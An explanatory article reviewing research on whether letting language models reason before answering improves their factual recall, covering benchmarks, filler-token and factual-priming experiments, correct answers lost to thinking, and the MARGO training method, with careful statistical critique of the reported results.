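# Does asking a language model to reason make its factual claims more accurate, or only more persuasive?

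## What is being asked and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many of the models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers first found that chains of thought helped with arithmetic. People also ask chatbots for plain facts, such as a date or a birthplace. The benefit is less obvious for these questions, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthplace the way they would work out a sum. Readers may also trust an answer more because it comes with reasons, whether or not it is right.

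A closed-book question is one that a model must answer from what it learned in training, without searching the web. For example, in *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can run with or without a chain of thought, who the tenth king of Nepal was. Without a chain of thought, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With one, it first listed the kings and then correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Now imagine an exchange that was not part of the experiment, in which the model answers "Jitari Malla" straight away, the user asks why, and the model writes a paragraph about dynasties and dates. To a reader who knows no Nepalese history, that paragraph may look much like the list of kings.

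People use the word "reasoning" for three different processes. When the model answers directly, any reasoning happens inside the network and isn't written out as text. When the model lists the kings first, the list can change the answer, because a model writes text in small pieces called "tokens", and each token depends on everything before it. When the model justifies "Jitari Malla" on request, it gives a post-hoc explanation. The reasons may be true, but they cannot have produced the name, because the model had already written it.

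### How a model comes to reason

In 2022, asking a model to reason meant changing the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before each question, with the steps written out, and the model imitated them. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from about 18% to about 57%. On single-step problems, the gain was tiny or negative. When the examples gave the steps after the answer, the models did about as well as with no steps, so the order mattered, at least in mathematics.

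*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) removed the examples from the prompt. It added the sentence "Let's think step by step", let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. This raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on the GSM8K math problems from 10.4% to 40.7%, but lowered it from 68.8% to 64.6% on a set of commonsense questions. A later survey, *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), likewise reports that step-by-step prompting helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and often makes a negligible difference on exams that test knowledge. These results give little reason to expect that prompting alone would make a model's factual claims more accurate.

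Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers of reasoning models added a training stage to make the model write a long chain of thought before every answer. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. The developer first trains the model on examples of long chains of thought, then applies reinforcement learning: the model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The problems are mostly mathematics, logic and code, because a computer can check those answers. This training does not directly reward recalling facts, so any improvement in recall is a side effect. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Ma and Hewitt tested four reasoning models on factual questions with and without the older instruction to think step by step, and concluded that,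 by default, such models do not recall facts as well as they could.

The raw chain of thought of a reasoning model is called its reasoning trace. Some models can answer with or without one, in a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. Alibaba's Qwen3 is a well-documented example. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training one model on examples of both kinds and letting users switch modes by adding a short flag to the message. In non-thinking mode, the software inserts an empty block where the trace would go, and the model continues to the answer (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). This is close to ideal for experiments because the same network, with the same stored facts, can answer the same question twice with only the trace differing.

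Switching a model's thinking on or off changes almost nothing but the reasoning trace, though it can also change the format of the request. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video, compared the official "off" setting with the "on" setting when its reasoning was limited to zero words. Neither produces any reasoning, but for several models, including Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 models, accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the emptied "on" setting. A difference of a few points between modes can therefore come from the request format alone. Comparisons between models need similar care because "thinking" can mean different things. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), it meant the built-in kind for Gemini 3 and GPT-5 but a step-by-step prompt for the older GPT-4.1.

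### What the user sees

Anthropic's *Thinking*, its documentation for developers who build on Claude, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. At most, developers receive a summary written by a different model, and the newer models return no thinking text by default. Developers cannot switch thinking off on the strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic used to be more open. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its thinking in full and that the Claude 4 models returned a summary.

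OpenAI likewise says its reasoning models produce internal reasoning tokens before they respond. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on the company's developer forum, users read the documentation to mean that they can request a summary of the reasoning but not the raw text. They found one exception, gpt-oss, a family of models that OpenAI released for anyone to run, with full reasoning traces that users can see.

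This matters for any experiment that shows people a model's reasoning. Participants who read a raw trace see what users of an open model can see, but users of a commercial chatbot are more likely to read a summary, or an explanation inside the answer. The model writes that explanation after the hidden trace has ended, when it has often settled on an answer, so the explanation is more like the Jitari Malla paragraph than the list of kings.

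### Accuracy, faithfulness and persuasion

Whether reasoning "helps" can be a question about accuracy, faithfulness or persuasiveness. Accuracy is how often the answers are right, which researchers measure by comparing them with a key. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what actually determined the answer. Reading the reasoning isn't enough to establish this, so researchers change the reasoning or the question and check whether the answer changes. Persuasiveness is how readily readers accept the answer, which only an experiment with people can measure.

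A good result on one of these implies nothing about the others. In the Nepal case, the answer was right and the list seems to have helped the model reach it. When Gekhman and colleagues turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its trace, except the statement of who the tenth king was, it still gave the right name. Given filler text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

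Another question in the same paper was about the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. With reasoning on, it gave the correct year, 2018, but in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. The model still answered 2018 when the researchers replaced the trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, so the correct answer did not depend on the trace's content.

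Wrong answers can also either follow from the written reasoning or depart from it. A model asked for the tenth king may leave one king off its list, count to ten and name the eleventh. The answer is false, but the list accurately shows how the model reached it. In contrast, Yao and colleagues describe models whose final answer does not match the chain of thought before it.

Any of these four texts could impress or put off a reader who knows no Nepalese history, because acceptance depends on the reader and the presentation as well as on the truth. A reader who catches a false statement in a trace has not shown that the answer is wrong. On one set of hard factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that 26.4% of the traces with at least one false fact still ended in a correct answer.

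### Right, wrong and declined

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly, and the wrong-answer rate is the share it answers incorrectly. Several papers call the wrong-answer rate the hallucination ratio, a hallucination being a false statement that a model presents as fact. Accuracy, the wrong-answer rate and the share of abstentions add up to 100%, so accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the remaining questions were wrong answers and how many were abstentions.

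If two models get the same 100 questions, model A might get 40 right and 20 wrong and decline the other 40, while model B gets 42 right and 58 wrong. B's accuracy over all 100 questions is two points higher, but it makes almost three times as many errors, and 42% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 67% of A's.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that gives one point for a right answer, zero for declining to answer and −*p* for a wrong answer. A then scores 40 − 20*p* and B scores 42 − 58*p*, so A is ahead when *p* exceeds 2/38, or about 0.05. A is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

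Real models differ this much. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's own reasoning models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy. Both models reason before they answer, so the gap also shows that reasoning alone does not determine how willing a model is to guess.

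Another common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. It deliberately ignores the wrong answers in the sample if any answer is right. If a model gets a question right one time in ten, independently each time, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Pass@k is a good way to find out whether a model can produce a fact at all. It is a poor guide to the accuracy a user can expect, because the user normally gets one answer, and with ten would still have to choose among them. One way to choose is self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several chains of thought.

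### What readers accept

The basic measure of how readers respond is the acceptance rate, the share of a model's answers that people judge correct or adopt. It has to be counted separately for right and wrong answers. Adopting a wrong answer is called overreliance. Discrimination is a reader's ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, as distinct from a general tendency to accept more answers.

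The figures below are invented. Readers judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, under three kinds of display.

| What readers see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60 | 40 | 120 |
| Answer with fluent reasons | 75 | 55 | 120 |
| Answer with reasons that expose mistakes | 75 | 25 | 150 |

Fluent reasons raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 15 points, so readers become more trusting but judge no better. Reasons that expose mistakes also raise acceptance of right answers by 15 points, but they lower acceptance of wrong ones, so readers get better at telling right answers from wrong. An experiment that measured only acceptance of right answers would find the same result for both kinds of reasons.

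The proportion of right answers can also mislead. Suppose 90% of the answers are right instead of half. With the same acceptance rates, readers who see the answer alone judge correctly 60% of the time, and readers who see fluent reasons do so 72% of the time. The reasons seem to help, but only because they make readers accept more answers from a model that is usually right. If only 30% of the answers are right, the same reasons lower correct judgements to 54%. Researchers can combine the two acceptance rates into a single measure of discrimination, but one needs to see both rates first.

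### The question sets

Most of the closed-book experiments use a few public question sets. SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, has 4,326 short questions, each with one answer that should not change over time. One question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The question writers kept a question only if OpenAI models got it wrong in at least one of four attempts. A language model grades the responses, and a wrong name counts as incorrect even when the response expresses uncertainty about it.

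Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed errors and near-duplicates (the original had 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities) and favoured questions that three leading models had all missed. A typical question is "From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree?" (the University of Massachusetts Amherst). They classify only 3.7% of the questions as needing reasoning and 7.3% as needing several steps, so a gain from thinking on this set can hardly come from breaking problems into parts. Models allowed to search the web score nearly 100%. Both versions test obscure facts picked for difficulty, so low scores on them don't show how often a chatbot errs in ordinary use.

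*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) is older and easier. It contains about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, such as "In which country did the Battle of El Alamein take place?" (Egypt). Each question comes with documents because the set was designed to test reading. Researchers who use it closed-book, as Yao and colleagues do, leave the documents out.

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues introduced EntityQuestions in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) to test search systems. They took 24 kinds of fact from the database Wikidata and used fixed templates to turn them into questions like "Where was Arve Furset born?" The wording is so plain that when a model answers incorrectly, it has almost certainly failed to recall the fact rather than to understand the question.

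FRAMES differs from the other benchmarks in that each of its 824 questions draws on between two and fifteen Wikipedia articles (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2024, *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*). One question asks who won the Oscar for costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won his for best actor. To answer it, a model has to find the year of DiCaprio's win, subtract sixteen, and then find the costume design winner. The set was designed for systems that search. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% of the questions correctly without search and 72.9% when given all the relevant articles. A model answering from memory can fail because it lacks a fact or because it combines the facts badly, and a chain of thought might help with either.

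## Why switching reasoning on helps models recall facts

Reasoning can obviously help when a question has parts. For example, a model asked for the tenth king of Nepal can list the kings and count to the tenth. But most questions about single facts can't be broken down this way, and the model's weights either contain the answer or they don't. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps with these questions too, then analyzed the reasoning traces to see why it does.

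The researchers used three models that can run with reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each model answered the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, up to 100 times per question in each mode. The researchers used only four of the 24 kinds of fact in EntityQuestions: the author of a work, a person's spouse, a musician's record label and a product's manufacturer. These have definite answers that are hard to guess, which matters when a model gets 100 tries. Lucky guesses are more likely on SimpleQA Verified because some of its answers are years, and a spread of guesses around the right year will often include it.

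The main measure was pass@k. If *c* of the 100 answers to a question are right, the usual estimate of it is

1 − C(100 − *c*, *k*) / C(100, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. A question with only two right answers in 100 scores 2% at *k* = 1 but 75% at *k* = 50.

Gekhman and colleagues chose pass@k because they wanted to know which answers a model can produce at all, not only the one it usually gives. If reasoning only made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce without reasoning, the model with reasoning off would catch up as *k* grew. Earlier studies of mathematics and code had mostly found this pattern when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning. On factual questions, however, all three models had a higher pass@k with reasoning on, even at large *k*. The researchers concluded that reasoning brings out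 answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it.

Reasoning did not help more on complex questions than on simple ones, which suggests that the gains don't come from splitting questions into hidden steps. The comparison is rough, because SimpleQA Verified contains so few complex questions.

### Extra computation

A language model passes each token through the same fixed stack of layers, and the calculations at later tokens can use results from earlier ones. Adding tokens before the answer therefore lets the model do more calculation. This extra calculation alone might help the model recall a fact, even if the content of the reasoning trace were useless.

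To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with repetitions of "Let me think.", as in the Mary Engle Pennington example. This raised accuracy on a single answer from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With real traces, accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9%, though these figures come from a later analysis that left out a few of the questions. So when the model gives only one answer, meaningless text seems to provide most of the benefit of a real trace. Over the whole range of *k*, however, real traces did better than any amount of filler.

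Thinking mode itself might also help, since developers train models to do well in it. To control for this, the researchers replaced the trace with a single "Let me think.", which keeps the model in thinking mode but removes the extra tokens. With this replacement, the model answered the Pennington question with a wrong year.

Gekhman and colleagues suspect some bias in favour of thinking mode, but this can't explain why pass@k rose when they lengthened the filler within that mode. On SimpleQA Verified, it rose, with small fluctuations, up to about 2,048 tokens. The benefit shrank at 4,096 tokens and further at 8,192 and 16,384. Longer genuine thinking also brings little improvement on factual questions, though its content changes along with its length.

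Filler made no difference in experiments on models released before 2024, but Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports that it can help newer models. Without any reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of a set of fairly easy competition mathematics problems right. It got 51% right, still without reasoning, when filler such as a string of numbers came before the answer.

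*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found similar gains in open models on tasks that involve recall. When Kimi K2 had to recall two numbers and add them, 50 counting tokens raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which fits the explanation because the network can't process a question it hasn't yet received. Kimi K2 had no reinforcement learning for chains of thought either, so a model can use filler without having learned to reason at length.

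### Recalled facts

Real traces still did better than filler, so their content must matter too. Most listed candidate answers, stated related facts or planned a search that the model couldn't run, and few contained anything like a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts explained the advantage over filler. When people think of one thing, they recall related things more easily. A model that writes down facts related to a question may similarly make the right answer more probable. The researchers call this factual priming.

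To isolate the facts, the researchers filtered each reasoning trace with a series of prompts to Gemini models. One prompt extracted every complete, self-contained statement of fact and left out plans, keywords and interpretations of the question. Another removed facts that only restated the question. The last removed statements that revealed the answer, and they ran it twice, once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had given. They then gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either in place of the trace with reasoning on or as extra context with reasoning off. In each mode, they compared these facts with filler text of similar length.

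The facts clearly worked better than the filler in both modes. On EntityQuestions, the list of facts in thinking mode worked as well as the full trace and used far less computation. The king of Nepal example comes from this experiment.

The filter for revealing statements deliberately removed only those that tied the answer to the question. A list could still mention Birendra in another connection, and a model can more easily produce a name that is already in its context. The researchers therefore repeated the reasoning-off test with a stricter filter, which removed every fact that contained the answer or a more or less specific version of it. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than filler. Some of the benefit thus seems to come from having the answer in the list as one candidate among several, and some from facts that don't mention it.

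Priming may not explain the whole effect. Listing nine kings may make the tenth easier to recall, but it also rules out nine wrong answers, and the experiment can't separate the two. In both cases, the model is using the content of the trace, not just its length.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, turned the idea into a training method. They gave a model a question with up to ten loosely relevant facts, none of which contained the answer, and trained it to write down the missing facts. A separate model, which the training left unchanged, then answered from the combined list. With Qwen2.5-7B, the added facts raised accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, from 32.7% to 40.9%. This is weaker evidence for priming than a test with the answers removed, because the training rewarded any facts that led to a correct answer, including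 any that stated the answer. But it suggests that models hold useful facts that they fail to use when they answer directly.

### False facts along the way

The facts in a reasoning trace come from the same fallible memory as the answer. To find out how much false facts matter, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash use a web search to check each fact extracted from the traces. They excluded traces that stated no facts or whose facts Gemini couldn't judge true or false. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

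The researchers told the checker to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence for it, so some of the "false" facts may be true but obscure. They checked 20 of its labels by hand and agreed with all of them, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

A gap like this can appear even if false facts in a trace don't affect its answer. Suppose a model produces 100 traces for each of two questions. On the easy question, 80 traces are clean (free of false facts), and 90% of the answers are right whether the trace is clean or not. On the hard question, only 20 traces are clean, and 10% of the answers are right either way. Across all 200 traces, 74% of the clean ones end in a right answer, compared with 26% of the others. The entire gap arises because the hard question produces both more false facts and more wrong answers.

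To hold difficulty constant, Gekhman and colleagues compared reasoning traces of the same question. They kept questions with at least ten clean traces, meaning traces without a false fact, and at least ten with one. They then dropped questions on which both groups were always right or always wrong. For each remaining question, they plotted the share of right answers among the traces with a false fact against the share among the clean traces. If false facts made no difference, the points should scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, which the researchers took as evidence that false facts are associated with wrong answers even when difficulty is the same.

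But noise alone can push such a slope below 1. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, whether or not its trace contains false facts. Among ten clean traces, it may be right seven times by chance. Its rate among the other traces will still be about 50%, so the point falls below the diagonal. If the clean traces instead yield fewer correct answers than expected, the point falls above it. Points at the right of the plot therefore tend to lie too low and those at the left too high, which flattens the fitted line, an effect called regression dilution.

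How much it matters depends on the number of traces. If false facts had no effect, the expected slope of an ordinary fitted line would be

*V* / (*V* + *N*),

where *V* is the variance of the true success rates across questions and *N* is the average sampling variance of the rate among clean traces. For a question with true rate *p* and *n* clean traces, the sampling variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Suppose the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then *V* is 1/12, and *p*(1 − *p*) averages 1/6. With ten clean traces per question, *N* is 1/60 and the expected slope is 0.83, almost exactly what the researchers found. With 50 clean traces per question, it is 0.96.

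Ten clean traces was the minimum, and many questions must have had more, so noise probably explains only part of the shortfall. It would explain more if the true rates were close together, and less if the researchers forced the line through the origin. Either way, a slope of 0.84 isn't enough to show that false facts lower accuracy.

An average difference between the two groups would be a better test, because noise in individual questions doesn't bias an average. The paper's last experiment comes close to providing one. The researchers asked how accurate the model would be if it could keep only its better traces. For each question, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen trace from a given group was right, and then averaged over questions:

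| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Traces whose facts are all correct score 1.1 points higher on one set, and 1.4 on the other, than the full group of traces that state facts (the middle row). The comparison is between traces of the same question, so difficulty can't produce the gain. Because the middle row includes the all-correct traces, the difference is smaller than it would be if they were compared only with traces containing false facts. Even so, the figures suggest an average gap of only a few points within a question, compared with 15 and 39 points in the combined data. Most of that larger gap probably reflects hard questions.

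It is still uncertain whether false facts cause the remaining gap, because a model that was already likely to give a wrong answer may write false facts that fit it. Researchers could test this by changing only one true fact in a trace to a false one and letting the model finish.

Users can't yet get the total gain from selection, which was 3.4 points on SimpleQA Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. Gekhman and colleagues simulated the selection with traces they had already collected, leaving out 25 and 39 questions, respectively, for which one of the groups was empty. They also relied on an outside checker with web search, which a user could simply use to look up the answer. The researchers see the result as a guide for training, where developers could reward a model for traces that state correct facts so that it needs no checker later.

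### Stored but hard to reach

Extra computation and priming can help a model recall a fact only if its weights store that fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues examined this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they turned thinking off and gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. The model then had to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

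A fact counted as known only if the model, without the article's text, could answer each of four questions about it correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the order of the article, such as asking where the band Oasis played their first gig. The other two reversed that order, such as asking which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they still failed to recall 26–34% with thinking off and 11–12% with thinking on. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts it hadn't stored. One would expect this difference if thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored.

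Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from rarely viewed articles and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on questions in the original order. Without thinking, reversed questions were usually harder for the models, except when the models only had to pick the answer from a list. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models store the link in both directions and that the difficulty is in retrieving it.

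The storage test is more lenient than the recall test, which makes the gap between storage and recall look larger. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. The article's text may also help a model infer a fact it hasn't stored. For example, a hundred words about a Manchester band narrow down where it first played. The researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess, but the 95–98% figure for storage may still be a little high. The 26–34% figure is not an error rate for ordinary questions, because a single wrong answer in four counts as a failure.

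In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt compared the accuracy of single answers with reasoning on and off, turning it off by forcing the model to leave its reasoning block empty. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open models, improved from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 24.6% to 30.7% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Olmo-3-7B-Think improved from 41.4% to 55.1% on TriviaQA. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved only from 11.8% to 12.7%, perhaps because it had stored fewer facts to recover. Emptying the reasoning block can itself lower accuracy by a few points, but that is unlikely to explain the larger models' gains of 14 and 15 points on TriviaQA.

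Ma and Hewitt also trained GPT-OSS-20B by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The average reasoning trace grew only from 94 tokens to 107, and the traces did not look consistently better reasoned. Often the trained model just stated the right answer sooner.

Training can bring out stored facts even without written reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three models for correct direct answers and removed from the test any fact that appeared in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions. After training, one or two answers were often as good as the best of 16 or 32 answers before it. Given 256 attempts, the original model could usually produce the same facts, so training had mostly made rare correct answers common.

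Their results also suggest that "unreachable" is too strong a word. The trained models correctly answered 6–13% of the questions whose right answer never appeared in 128 samples before training. An answer missing from 100 samples may therefore still be in the weights, but with a very low probability of being produced. Training brought no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, though, where the models rarely produced a right answer to begin with.

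### What a user with one answer gains

The improvement at *k* = 1 matters most to a user who sees one answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was about 7 points on SimpleQA Verified and 11 on EntityQuestions. These gains are worthwhile, but more than 70% of the answers on SimpleQA Verified were still not correct.

A higher pass@k doesn't always help users. If reasoning makes a model's answers more varied, the model will give the right answer at least once on more questions, but it will become less reliable on questions it used to get right. For example, a model that answered one question correctly in seven of eight attempts and another in none might, with reasoning, get the first right three times and the second once. Its pass@8 would double from 50% to 100%, but its average accuracy would fall from 44% to 25%.

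Calderon and colleagues tested for this by counting how many questions a model got right at least once in eight attempts and how many it got right nearly every time. Thinking raised both counts in models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so their users should get right answers more often and more consistently. In Google's Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, the first count rose but the second fell. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both with a similar prompt. The models also differ in size and data, so training may not fully explain the difference. Still, a rise in the first count, known as pass@k, after a step-by-step prompt is poor evidence that a user will get better answers.

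None of these figures shows how abstentions changed, and Calderon and colleagues excluded the few responses that didn't attempt an answer. A gain of 7 points could mean that the model corrected some errors, or that it guessed on questions it would otherwise have declined and got some right. The averages also combine gains with losses, as Calderon and colleagues note that some facts a model knew with thinking off became unknown when they switched it on.

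## Correct answers lost to thinking, and the part training plays

If thinking raises a model's accuracy by four points, it may have corrected 4% of the answers and left the rest alone, or it may have corrected 12% and spoiled 8%. To find out which, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, compared answers with and without thinking, question by question. They gave the TriviaQA questions to five sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion parameters (1.7B) to 32 billion. The last three columns below are calculated from their counts.

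| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 12.32% | 5.38% | 24.7% | 31.6% | 22% |
| 4B | 12.15% | 5.83% | 39.8% | 46.1% | 15% |
| 8B | 11.74% | 7.50% | 52.2% | 56.4% | 14% |
| 14B | 10.45% | 6.75% | 59.1% | 62.8% | 11% |
| 32B | 10.22% | 6.27% | 61.2% | 65.1% | 10% |

The 8B model got 52.18% of the questions right with thinking off and 56.42% with thinking on. It got 44.68% right in both modes, 7.50% only with thinking off, and 11.74% only with thinking on. So accuracy rose by about four points with thinking on, but the model then got about one in seven of the questions it got right without thinking (7.50 out of 52.18) wrong.

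The 1.7B model lost more than a fifth of its right answers, while the 32B model lost a tenth. The 32B model also corrected a larger share of its wrong answers, 26% compared with 16%. Its accuracy rose by 4 points, less than the 1.7B model's 7, because it had far fewer wrong answers to correct.

Wang and colleagues call these losses "thinking-induced hallucination". In one example, Qwen3 correctly answered "Australia" when asked which country administers Christmas Island. With thinking on, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". The researchers counted "I don't know" as incorrect, so the "right to wrong" column includes false answers as well as any cases where a model became unsure and declined to answer.

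### How many losses are due to chance

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, even in the same mode. To find out how many correct answers are lost because of thinking, we need to know how many are lost when the model answers twice without thinking. Wang and colleagues don't give this baseline.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* without thinking and *q* with thinking. The chance that a right answer turns wrong is *p*(1 − *q*), and the chance that a wrong answer turns right is (1 − *p*)*q*. If thinking makes no difference, *p* = *q* and both chances equal *p*(1 − *p*), which is 25% for a question the model gets right half the time.

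Chance could even account for all the losses in the 8B row. Suppose a model always gets 32.9% of the questions right and 28.6% wrong, whether or not it thinks. On each of the other 38.5%, it has a 50% chance of being right without thinking and a 61% chance with it. Thinking never makes this model worse at any question. But if it answers each question once in each mode, 38.5% × 0.5 × 0.39, or 7.5%, of the questions would go from right to wrong, and 38.5% × 0.5 × 0.61, or 11.7%, from wrong to right, the same percentages as for the real model.

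The rise in accuracy doesn't have this problem, because random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out on average. The table is therefore good evidence that thinking helps overall, but not of how often it makes a correct answer wrong.

Wang and colleagues' selection of questions for a later training experiment gives better evidence that the modes differ on particular questions. They had Qwen3-4B answer 76,523 questions six times in each mode. They kept the 5,660 questions on which direct answering was right at least five more times than thinking, or thinking was right all six times and direct answering never. If the model had a 50% chance of being right on every question in both modes, about 260 questions would pass this test by luck, and any other shared probability would give fewer.

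The researchers say the set includes questions of both kinds, but they don't report how many favoured direct answering. They set a looser threshold for those questions, perhaps because there were fewer of them. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking made some known facts unknown. This also suggests that some losses are real, since they counted a fact as known only after repeated right answers.

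Wang and colleagues also point to phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure" in the reasoning traces where a correct answer was lost, and suggest that thinking amplifies a model's uncertainty. But a model uncertain of a fact would probably produce such phrases whether or not its answer changed, and the researchers don't compare these traces with ones that ended in correct answers.

Losses were much rarer in mathematics. On GSM8K, thinking turned 5.99% of the 8B model's answers from wrong to right and 0.88% from right to wrong. On Natural Questions, which is made up of Google searches, the figures were 9.42% and 8.12%, so gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues explain the difference by noting that steps in a mathematical problem can build on the information given. A question about who governs an island contains no information that a model could use to correct a false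 memory.

### Training a model against its own direct answers

To reduce the losses, Wang and colleagues developed a training method called MARGO. It is based on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Normally, the model thinks before every answer in the group, so a line of thought can score above average even if the model would have done better without thinking.

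MARGO mixes the two modes:

1. The model answers each question eight times, six times with thinking and twice without.
2. A second model compares each answer with the key. A right answer scores +1 and any other answer −1, with a bonus of 0.05 for correct formatting.
3. The method subtracts the average score of all eight answers from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
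4. Training strengthens or weakens each answer according to the result.

For example, suppose both direct answers are right but only two of the six thinking answers are. Leaving aside the bonus and the division, the average score is 0, so a right thinking answer gets +1 and a wrong one gets −1. If the group contained only thinking answers, with the same success rate, the average would be −1/3, and a right answer would get +1.33 and a wrong one −0.67. Including the direct answers therefore lowers every thinking answer's score by a third of a point.

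In general, a thinking answer with score *R* gets

(*R* − *T*) + (1 − *a*)(*T* − *D*),

where *T* and *D* are the average scores of thinking and direct answers, and *a* is the share of thinking answers in the group, here 0.75. The second term is negative when thinking does worse than answering directly and positive when it does better.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of factual questions, including TriviaQA, SimpleQA and HotpotQA. MARGO gave the best result on every set for both models. The table shows average accuracy.

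| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Thinking on | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Thinking on, after thinking-only training | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| MARGO | 25.5% | 29.6% |

Accuracy in mathematics did not fall. The researchers also trained a small classifier to decide from the question alone whether the model should think. It averaged 21.5%, compared with 26.6% for always thinking, so it does not help users decide when to switch thinking off.

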